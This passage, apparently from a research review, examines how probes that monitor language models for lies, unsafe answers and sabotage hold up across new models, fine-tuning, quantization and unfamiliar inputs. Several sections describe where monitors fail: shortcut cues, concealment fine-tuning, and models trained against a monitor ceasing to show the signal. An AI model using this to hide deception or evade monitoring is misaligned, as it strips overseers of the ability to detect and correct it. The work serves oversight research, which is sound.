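This comparison changes two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two by adding a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that both models' trees contain. In the example with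 six inputs, each tree has five links. The models share the three links within pairs (cat–dog, car–van and oak–elm) but not the two between pairs, so they score 60%.

On the same 204 pairs of models, the tree score generally rose with capability, much as the neighbour score did. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. Models therefore seem to converge on some global relationships as well as local ones, so the Aristotelian hypothesis may be too narrow.

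You et al. then also required distances to agree. A neighbour or link that both models share now has a weight of exp(−|ln r| / τ), where r is the ratio of its distances in the two models after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The second column below shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model, and the others show how much of the original scores remained.

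| τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, since any mismatch lowers the score more at a smaller τ. The first row suggests that the distances typically differ by roughly 15% to 20%. In wide layers, a difference of that size can change which of two inputs is closer, because most distances are similar. The stronger evidence is that the upward trend with capability also flattened for both measures as the test became stricter. A study by You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

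### Similarity without learning

Shuffling provides a baseline for unrelated models, but two models can be similar for reasons other than what they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had a CKA of 0.864 before training, when their weights were random, and 0.612 afterwards. Texts that share words are already alike before a model processes them, and an untrained network can preserve some of that likeness. Shuffling may not remove it. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the score between unrelated random networks to zero, but their inputs were random numbers with no such structure. Comparisons between language models therefore need an untrained baseline too.

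Studies that compare language models with the brain have the same problem. In most of them, researchers record people's brain activity in a scanner as they read or listen to a text, then give a language model the same text. They fit a linear map from the model's activations to the recordings and test how well the map predicts brain activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better, and one found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of model size.

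A wider model also gives the linear map more inputs, so it may predict better without representing language in a more brain-like way. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of training by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Measured this way, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence as a whole supports convergence, though they accept that scale does not fully explain the similarity. The comparison that controls for width is better evidence than the raw trend for judging the narrower claim that size itself makes models more brain-like.

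Even if two models' representations are genuinely similar, that wouldn't show that they represent the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't determine what a representation is about. Suppose one model tracks whether statements are false, and another tracks whether most people would reject them. The two models could group almost any ordinary set of statements in the same way, but they would differ on popular misconceptions, where an overseer most needs to know which concept the probe detects. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also stresses that representational alignment depends on the test data as well as the models. High agreement on Wikipedia images and captions is therefore weak evidence that two models represent deception alike.

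### What a transfer method may assume

The safest assumption is that inputs that are close together in one capable model are more likely than chance to be close together in another. If false statements cluster in the old model, they will probably cluster to some extent in the new one, and a few labelled examples may be enough to find the cluster. The overlap of 1.6 neighbours in ten between a language model and a vision model probably understates the overlap between two generations of language model, because those have more in common.

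Treating the new model as a rotated copy of the old one assumes much more than fitting a general linear map does, because rotation preserves every distance. The evidence that distances match between models is poor, and so is the case for reusing a probe's threshold unchanged. If one model's units are stretched versions of the other's, the distances will differ, but a linear map can undo the stretching. An overseer can't tell from any of the similarity scores whether such a map exists for a particular concept, and so has to fit one and test it on new inputs.

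## How to carry a probe to a new or updated model

In the earlier example of two models with swapped units, a probe for falsehood read length in the second model. A rotation causes the same problem. Suppose that model A stores truth on its first axis and language on its second, and that model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. Four sentences might then have these activations:

| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
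|---|---|---|
| True, English | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| True, French | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| False, English | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| False, French | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

A probe trained on A has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0, so it labels a sentence true when the first number is positive. It gets all four sentences right in A. In B, it labels both French sentences true and both English ones false, so it now sorts sentences by language rather than by truth.

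The probe fails even though the two models are equally invariant. Translating a sentence never changes its position on either model's truth axis, and a probe trained only on B's English sentences would classify the French ones perfectly.

### Why copying fails

Training does little to determine which direction represents a concept, because later layers can learn to use the concept from almost any direction. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network on handwritten digits several times from scratch in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. The digits ended up at different coordinates each time, but the distances between them stayed about the same.

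Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried copying probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. On multiple-choice trivia, the copied probes had an average AUROC of 48.0%, against 96.6% for probes used on their own model. Individual scores ranged from 19.6% to 69.5%, as one might expect if the copied weights pointed in an arbitrary direction. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, got similar results with detectors for hallucinations (fluent but false answers), which scored between 47% and 52% when trained on one model's activations and tested on another's.

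Copying a probe works better when the new model descends from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports rotations of 30° to 35° after distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. The old probe's AUROC rose or fell by only about 1 point. The four sentences above show how a probe can still work after such a rotation. A's probe would classify all of them correctly after a rotation of 30°, and would make its first mistake at about 63°. The size of the rotation didn't reliably predict the change in AUROC, so an overseer can't measure the angle instead of testing the probe.

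### Retraining, mapping and anchors

An alternative to copying a probe is to train a new one. The number of new labels needed depends on the property. A false statement is still false when a new model processes it, so the overseer only has to run the old labelled statements through the new model. Labels for the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is lying or about to make a mistake, have to be collected again using the new model's behaviour.

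Even then, retraining can take little labelled data. Bakker and Louizos used 600 labelled examples per model to train ordinary probes for unsafe answers, which reached average AUROCs of 96.5% on BeaverTails prompts and 88.6% on a second set. But it is difficult to find enough unsafe answers. When they gave the BeaverTails prompts to three newer models, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the answers were unsafe. At those rates, a thousand answers would include 10 to 48 unsafe ones, and a safer model would produce even fewer.

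Larger models may need fewer labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares versions of the open model OLMo-3. With a million labels, probe error was 0.111 on the 7-billion-parameter base model and 0.072 on the 32-billion-parameter one. Training the models further as assistants also lowered a truth probe's error at every label count tested. These results support the claim that larger models are easier to oversee, but the paper compares only two sizes.

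A second option is to learn a mapping between the models. The overseer runs both on the same unlabelled text and finds the matrix M and constant vector c that minimise the average of

|M·h_B(x) + c − h_A(x)|²

where h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two models' activations for input x. The old probe then scores M·h_B(x) + c instead of h_B(x). In the example with four sentences, M would simply rotate B's activations back by 90 degrees.

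Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned mappings to transfer interventions, which change a model's behaviour by changing its activations, from one model to another. Bakker and Louizos point out that this approach needs a separate mapping for every pair of models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also uses learned mappings, between models of different sizes in the same family. Some probes trained on one model worked on the other without further training. The study fitted its mappings on general internet text, and only between models with the same tokenizer.

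Fitting the mapping M on general text could be a weakness. With 4,096 activations in each model, M contains about 17 million numbers, and the fit reduces error mainly along directions in which the text varies a lot. If the text contains hardly any deception, an error in the deception direction adds little to the average error, so M can look accurate overall and still make a deception probe less accurate.

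The third option needs no mapping. The overseer chooses a fixed set of anchor examples, a₁ to aₖ, and describes each input by its angles to them:

r(x) = (angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₖ))

An overseer trains the probe on these k angles in the old model. To use it on a new model, they run the same anchors through that model and calculate the angles there. The probe's input is always k numbers, whatever the model's size.

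| Method | New labels needed to build it | Likely causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old probe | None | The concept's direction has moved |
| Retrain | Yes, if the property concerns the model's own behaviour | Too few harmful examples |
| Learn a mapping | None, but both models must process the same text | The text rarely contains the concept, or no linear mapping fits |
| Use anchors | None, but the new model must process the anchors | The new model stretches or shifts its activations, or the anchors are unlike the inputs |

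### Angles under rotation and stretching

We use the true English sentence as the only anchor and add a model C that multiplies A's second axis by four. The true French sentence, for example, moves from (2, −1) to (2, −4). The table shows each sentence's angle to the anchor.

| Sentence | Model A | Model B (rotated) | Model C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, English | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| True, French | 53° | 53° | 127° |
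| False, English | 127° | 127° | 53° |
| False, French | 180° | 180° | 180° |

An anchored probe trained on A could label a sentence true when its angle with the anchor is below 90°. It would work equally well on B, because rotation preserves angles. On C, it would label the true French sentence false and the false English sentence true. Language accounts for most of the distance between sentences in C, so the angle depends more on whether a sentence shares the anchor's language than on whether it shares the anchor's truth value.

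The original probe, with weights (1, 0), still works on C because stretching the second axis leaves the first unchanged. The anchored probe fails on C but works on B, where copying the original probe fails. A learned mapping could handle both B and C.

Shifting all the activations also changes the angles. Adding 10 to every first coordinate in A puts all four sentences within 12° of the anchor and makes the false English sentence the closest to it. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs activations to be roughly centred on zero, which the normalisation steps in many networks help to ensure.

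Their central assumption is that differences between training runs preserve angles. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues that random starting weights and the order of the data rotate, reflect or evenly rescale the activations, none of which changes an angle. But models from different developers also differ in design and training data, and their distances agree poorly, which suggests some uneven stretching.

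Anchors can still help when the training data differ. Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec word vectors, which were trained on different text. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. The average rose to 0.86 when they described each word by its similarity to each of 300 anchor words.

### How well anchored probes transfer

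Bakker and Louizos tested whether the method also works for monitoring language models. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one list before calculating the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.

The trivia and safety experiments used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The trivia probes predicted either which answer the model would choose or which answer was correct. The safety probes predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would label an answer unsafe. The mathematics experiments used four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens whether the finished solution would be right.

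Bakker and Louizos treated each model in turn as the new one. They took the probes trained on the other models, picked the one that worked best across those models, and applied it unchanged to the new model. They used no labels from the new model, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled data from several older ones.

They measured how much of a probe's advantage over guessing survived the move:

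share kept = (AUROC of the moved probe − 50%) / (AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the new model − 50%)

The average was 99.1% for the model's choice of answer, 90.7% for the correct answer, 85.0% for safety and 88.1% for mathematics. Using angles did little in itself to lower scores. On the same model, anchored probes scored between 1.6 points lower and 3.9 points higher than ordinary ones in the trivia, safety and mathematics averages.

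These shares look less impressive at a fixed false-positive rate. In the next table, "recall" is the share of positive cases a probe catches when it flags 10% of negative cases. "Own" means an anchored probe trained on the new model.

| Task | AUROC, own | AUROC, moved | Recall, own | Recall, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, SciQ | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 94.9% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
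| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 87.5% | 83.6% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 81.8% | 78.0% | 49.1% | 38.7% |

On BeaverTails, moving the probe raised the share of unsafe answers it missed from 18.0% to 36.5%. A 10% false-positive rate is also high, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would have to review 100,000 of them.

The choice of source model mattered too. Without selection, the average AUROC on BeaverTails was 81.1% instead of 86.4%. A probe moved from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.9%, worse than guessing, although one moved in the opposite direction scored 82.9%. Across both sets of safety prompts, probes moved between models of similar size did no better than those moved between the 3–4B and 7–8B groups.

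Another experiment supports premise 3, that different models form compatible concepts. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the new model and tried to match the 600 anchors across models using only the distances between them. They matched 20.7% correctly, against 0.16% by chance. Matching was much more accurate within a model family than across families, for example 46.8% against 5.3% on Toxic-chat.

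### From small models to large ones

Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Given a question from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and two possible answers, each probe had to identify the correct one.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on 1B | AUROC on 8B | AUROC on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| 8B | 51.2% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
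| 70B | 50.5% | 76.0% | 96.0% |

The 1B model's probe did almost as well on the 70B model as a probe trained there, while the 70B model's probe did no better than guessing on the 1B model. This helps overseers, who will more often need to move a probe to a larger model than to a smaller one. Developers could also do some of the labelling and testing on a small model, which costs less to run. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features the 1B probe uses remain predictive in larger models, whereas the larger models' probes rely on distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

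A less encouraging explanation is that the probes detect only which answer the model favours. A capable model usually chooses the correct answer, so such a probe would look like a good truth probe, but it would fail on a model that mostly guesses. The trivia results fit this. Probes for the model's choice transferred almost perfectly, while how well probes for the correct answer transferred depended closely on the new model's accuracy (rank correlation 0.976 across 36 combinations of model and dataset). On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3.2-3B was right only 55.8% of the time, and probes from other models averaged 46.4%. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well, so the model did contain the information that the transferred probes missed.

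If the moved probes detect the favoured answer, the 94.8% result is weak evidence about whether they would catch a 70B model giving an answer it represents as false. A better test would use questions that the large model gets wrong, or answers it gives when instructed to lie.

### When transfer fails

Bakker and Louizos then applied the chosen probes to models from other families. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, probes for correct trivia answers averaged 94.4%. The mathematics probe scored 52.4%, but an anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 78.7%. With half the training data (1,000 examples), the scores were similar, at 53.1% and 78.5%. The model therefore represents whether its solution is going well, but in a form that the other models' probes can't detect. GPT-OSS was also the only model in the mathematics test that sends each token through only some of its components.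 This might explain the failure, but Bakker and Louizos could not separate its effect from that of the model's other differences.

The safety results varied as well. On Toxic-chat, the moved probe scored 87.6% on OLMo-3-7B, close to the 89.6% of a probe trained directly on that model. On Gemma-3-12B, the corresponding scores were 72.6% and 86.9%. The BeaverTails results for these newer models are too noisy to add much because there were few unsafe answers.

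No label-free measure reliably predicted these failures. Agreement between two models' anchor-to-anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with the AUROC of the moved probes, and CKA was no more reliable. A few hundred unlabelled anchors are enough to move a probe, but testing whether it works requires labelled cases from the new model.

An overseer should also check whether the moved probe beats methods that need no probe. In the hallucination experiments by Deng and colleagues, detectors that used simple relations between tokens instead of raw activations scored 62% to 67% on new models. The model's perplexity on its own answer, which requires no training, scored about 63%. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored about 75%. Deng and colleagues then built a more complex detector that beat the simpler methods, but it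 needs labelled answers from several source models.

### Updates to the same model

Developers also update models without replacing them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after quantization and after fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it takes less memory and compute to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here using either LoRA, which learns a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

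Duan trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model should refuse. The tests covered 12 updates, six layers and five versions of each probe, with 2,520 completed test cells in total. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 5 points.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.2 points | 1.5% | 0% |
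| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.6 points | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (W8A8) | 120 | −0.6 points | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −3.7 points | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | −3.8 points | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −5.7 points | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The number of cells makes the fine-tuning result look more precise than it is. Merging LoRA's weights into the model barely changes what it computes, and almost exactly the same cells failed with and without merging. The main fine-tuning results come from only four training runs on each of two models. The contrast with quantization is still large and appeared in both models.

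Across all updates, 57.1% of the cells for the private-information monitor had large drops, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove private information, which may have changed the features that the privacy probe relied on. But fine-tuning for refusal did little damage to the refusal probe. An overseer therefore can't judge whether a probe still works just from what the update was meant to change.

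Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells Duan checked. The models still represented the property, but in a different direction. Duan also tried repairing the old probes by using unlabelled prompts to learn a mapping from the updated model's activations back to the original's. Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the mapping worked in all 111.

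A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or got back above 70%. That is a low standard, but the actual scores are more convincing. The privacy probe returned to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before the updates, and the probe for harmful requests also returned to its original level. Mappings fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two versions' activations.

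Anchors may also reduce how much a probe degrades when its model is updated. In Bakker and Louizos's version of the experiment, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 8.0 to 9.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 4.8 to 8.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the 3B model and 0.1 to 1.2 points on the 7B model. However, each standard probe used only one layer, and anchored probes that used one layer lost more than the standard ones on the 7B model, so the smaller losses may have come largely from combining layers.

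None of these experiments can show whether probes survive updates better in larger models. Duan tested one model with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, from different developers. Bakker and Louizos found smaller losses on the larger Qwen model, but that result comes from a single pair of models.

### Resetting the threshold

A probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still flag many more harmless cases, because all its scores may rise together and push those cases over the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 comparisons across 16 updates to public models, with both the probe and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts kept fixed. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

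The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its assistant version, but in only two of the other nine, mostly between assistant models. However, the researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups. In one comparison, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe instead flagged far fewer prompts of every kind, and the share of harmful ones it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by less than 0.6 points in all 18 comparisons, and Duan's criteria would have flagged none of them.

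The overseer can recalibrate the probe by keeping about 1,000 harmless prompts, running them through the updated model and moving the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble the ones the service receives, and the overseer still needs harmful examples to measure what the probe catches at the new threshold.

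This step is still needed after learning a mapping. In 27 tests by Shire and Kim, the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 after a general linear mapping, and in 13 after a mapping restricted to rotations and reflections. They also describe a study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 in which a mapping recovered much of the lost performance but sometimes left the probe worse than the frozen original. The frozen probe should therefore stay in the comparison until the mapped one has outperformed it.

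### An order of work

These results suggest trying the cheapest option first and testing each one on the same labelled cases:

1. Label some cases from the new model and set them aside for testing.
2. If the new model is an update of the old one, run the frozen probe. Reset its threshold on stored harmless prompts, then measure how many harmful cases it catches.
3. If it misses too many, learn a mapping from unlabelled text and reset the threshold again. For an independently trained model, start here and try an anchored probe as well.
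4. If neither is good enough, retrain on other labelled cases from the new model.

Learning a mapping requires activations from both models, so the overseer has to keep the old model or save its activations before it goes out of service.

The labelled test set doesn't have to be large. If a probe catches 80 of 100 harmful cases, its true recall probably lies between about 71% and 87%. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse like the one in Mistral, but not to choose between two probes whose recall differs by a few points. Getting 100 harmful cases may be the hardest part. One of Bakker and Louizos's three test sets for OLMo-3 contained no unsafe BeaverTails answers, so they couldn't calculate an AUROC for it. With a well-behaved model, an overseer may have to provoke harmful answers deliberately, and these may differ from those in ordinary use.

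## Whether monitors stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can fail even if the model never changes, because developers train a probe on one set of texts and then run it on whatever users send. If larger models form more invariant concepts, their probes should lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Evidence from 2026 supports this for some changes of input and contradicts it for others.

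### How a probe learns the wrong cue

A monitor tends to learn whatever best separates its labelled training examples, which may not be the property the overseer cares about. For example, researchers often collect lies by giving a model two system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), one asking for honesty and one for deception. Every lie in the training set then comes with the deceptive instruction.

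Suppose one unit rises by 1 when a statement is false, another rises by 3 when the prompt asks for deception, and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the training set pairs every false statement, and no true one, with a deception prompt, the best linear probe has weights (1, 3) and an AUROC of about 99% on new examples of the same kind. If every statement then comes with the same prompt, the second unit adds only noise, and the AUROC falls to 59%. A probe that used only the first unit would score 76% in both settings, so it would be the better monitor once the prompt stopped varying, despite its lower score on the original kind of data.

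*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) ran this kind of test on real models. In one dataset, the truthful answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from a persona that states falsehoods, so the label could be inferred from the system prompt alone. Only two of the existing probes failed on this dataset. Many more failed on a second dataset, where truthful and false answers came from the same persona. A new probe, trained without such cues, was the only one that stayed at or above 90% on all three models.

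Some of the failed probes seem to have learned to detect obedience. An ordinary assistant obeys its instructions by telling the truth, so such a probe would rank answers backwards for a persona that is supposed to state falsehoods. Testing for known cues like this one isn't enough. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trains a probe on the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it has just lied. On Gemma 4, this probe passed all three of the study's tests for known cues almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was 17.1% when the answers shared a persona.

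An overseer should test a probe for shortcuts on a held-out dataset with a different source, format and style, because a random sample of the training data contains the same cues. Training a new probe on part of the held-out data then shows whether the model still represents the property there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work by Kumar in which a change of writing style alone reduced the accuracy of probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance. Adding varied styles to the probes' training data restored nearly perfect detection, so the models had represented the property all along.

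### Different kinds of deception

Deception covers many behaviours, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and a probe trained to detect one may miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, then tested them on ten datasets. Some pairs were generic, while others described a specific kind of deception.

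| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 68.9% on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 72.1% on average |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 79.7% on average |
| Trained on part of the test dataset itself | At least 99.3% on nine of the ten |

The third figure is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each specialised probe by its score on the same dataset they used to evaluate it. To check the effect, they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it again scored highest in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of these sets but was among the best three on only 8.

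Specialised probes therefore help if the overseer knows what kind of deception to expect, but they close only about a third of the gap between the generic probe and one trained on the test dataset. The last row shows that the activations separate honest from deceptive answers very well, although probes trained on a dataset can exploit cues specific to it.

The generic probe scored only 37.4% on one dataset, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified the answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the generic probe reacts to answers that don't suit the role. The generic probe also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive.

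The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The choice was no less important for the larger model, but the two models come from different developers, so size is not the only difference between them.

Probes for uncertainty, which predict whether an answer is correct, are also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them on short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The probes were less accurate on a new dataset in the same format, and less accurate still when the format changed. Probes using raw activations worked best on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar data, where simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, lost less accuracy. More flexible, non-linear probes generally transferred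 worse than linear ones. An overseer who picks the probe with the best score on familiar data may therefore pick one that performs poorly on unfamiliar data.

The misleading directions are hard to identify, which makes it difficult to fix a probe by removing them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other deception datasets. Ranking directions by their usefulness on either the training data or the new data did not identify the set that transferred best.

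Some probes do generalize well to unfamiliar inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied a probe that detects when a model mixes up which details in a text belong together. Without retraining, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the number of competing details changed. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six. The probe may have been more robust because its target is much narrower than deception and has clear right answers.

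### Evidence that larger models help

Cooney and colleagues tested whether lies are easier to detect in more capable models. They prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. The prompts gave many different reasons for lying, and none appeared in the detectors' training data. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Two detectors used activations, one used the probabilities of the model's replies, and one was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. Since more capable models' lies were also easier to detect without using activations, the trend isn't specific evidence of more invariant representations.

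Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts something it knows from earlier in the conversation or from common knowledge. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on very different inputs, the long records that AI agents produce as they use software tools. The probes had to flag steps from the point where an agent began to act against its user's wishes.

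The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two tests of sabotage monitoring. The best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The next table shows SHADE-Arena recall at a 1% false-positive rate, using the best probe for each model. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Recall |
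|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 2 billion | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 9 billion | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 10 billion | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30 billion | 3 billion | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 45.6% |

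Probe recall rises steeply with model size in both the Qwen and Nemotron families, but Qwen's gain is complete by 27 billion parameters, and its three largest models differ by about 2 points. Model family also matters a great deal, since recall was far higher on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen than on the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron.

Neither more training data nor larger probes can explain the rise. Every model's probes were trained on the same transcripts. The 9-billion-parameter and 397-billion-parameter Qwen models have the same number of activations per layer, so their probes have the same number of parameters. The best probe design on both, EFC, caught 46.2% on the smaller model and 73.0% on the larger one.

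Training data and probe design also affect performance. On the largest Qwen model, increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the probe. On Kimi K3, another large open model, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 17.5 points. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed average AUROC by at most 0.5 points.

Larger probes did not reliably perform better. On the largest Qwen model, EFC caught 73.0% of the steps with 3.2 million parameters, a small transformer caught 50.3% with 7.3 million, and a set of simple non-linear probes caught 21.8% with 6.3 million. EFC and the transformer combine information across layers and tokens, while the simple probes use one token and treat each layer separately. But on the largest Nemotron, linear probes with 49,000 parameters in total did best. The AUROCs of the four designs were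 within 5 points of each other on both models, so AUROC again did not reflect large differences in recall.

Each model's probes also read transcripts of that model's own behaviour, so the test differed between models. The smallest Qwen model completed none of its main tasks, so its transcripts probably looked different from the others. Before each reading, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The choice of question changed AUROC by up to 33 points on the smallest Qwen model but by at most 6 on the others. The smallest model's scores may therefore be low partly because it doesn't understand the question. If so, oversight would still get easier with scale, but the gains should stop once a model is competent enough, as they seem to in Qwen.

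The recall figures are also optimistic for real use, because the researchers set each threshold on the test transcripts themselves.

Evidence from models trained to lie is less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter models to conceal aspects of their own behaviour, then trained new detectors on each fine-tuned model. The balanced accuracy of their own probe (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 81% on prompted lies to 65% on lies from the fine-tuned models. The balanced accuracy of a standard deception probe fell from 85% to 52%.

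The two probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated part of the test on the original models, which they instructed to behave the same way. The standard probe already scored close to chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie. Their own probe scored 85%, so fine-tuning the model probably caused that probe's score to fall.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of the same kinds of fine-tuned model and one kind of their own, and got AUROCs above 90% on five of the eight. How strongly the models favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether they had answered truthfully worked about as well as a measure, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

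Research that *The Truth Was Never Gone* reviews also indicates that a model trained against a monitor may stop showing the signal.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case in which larger models are less stable. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a linear probe on these activations to separate right answers from wrong ones, and called the direction defined by its weights the factuality direction.

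To track the direction during a conversation, they calculated a margin score:

margin = Σ (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

The sum covers all the questions in a set. If the right answer to one question scores 2 and the wrong answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −0.5 and 1.5, the question subtracts 2. A negative margin means the probe now tends to rate wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

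The margin became negative when Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth, then showed it two examples. The probe might therefore have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To separate the two, they retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, labelling each answer by whether it was factually true.

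They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, it discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative, so removing one known cue had not made the probe robust.

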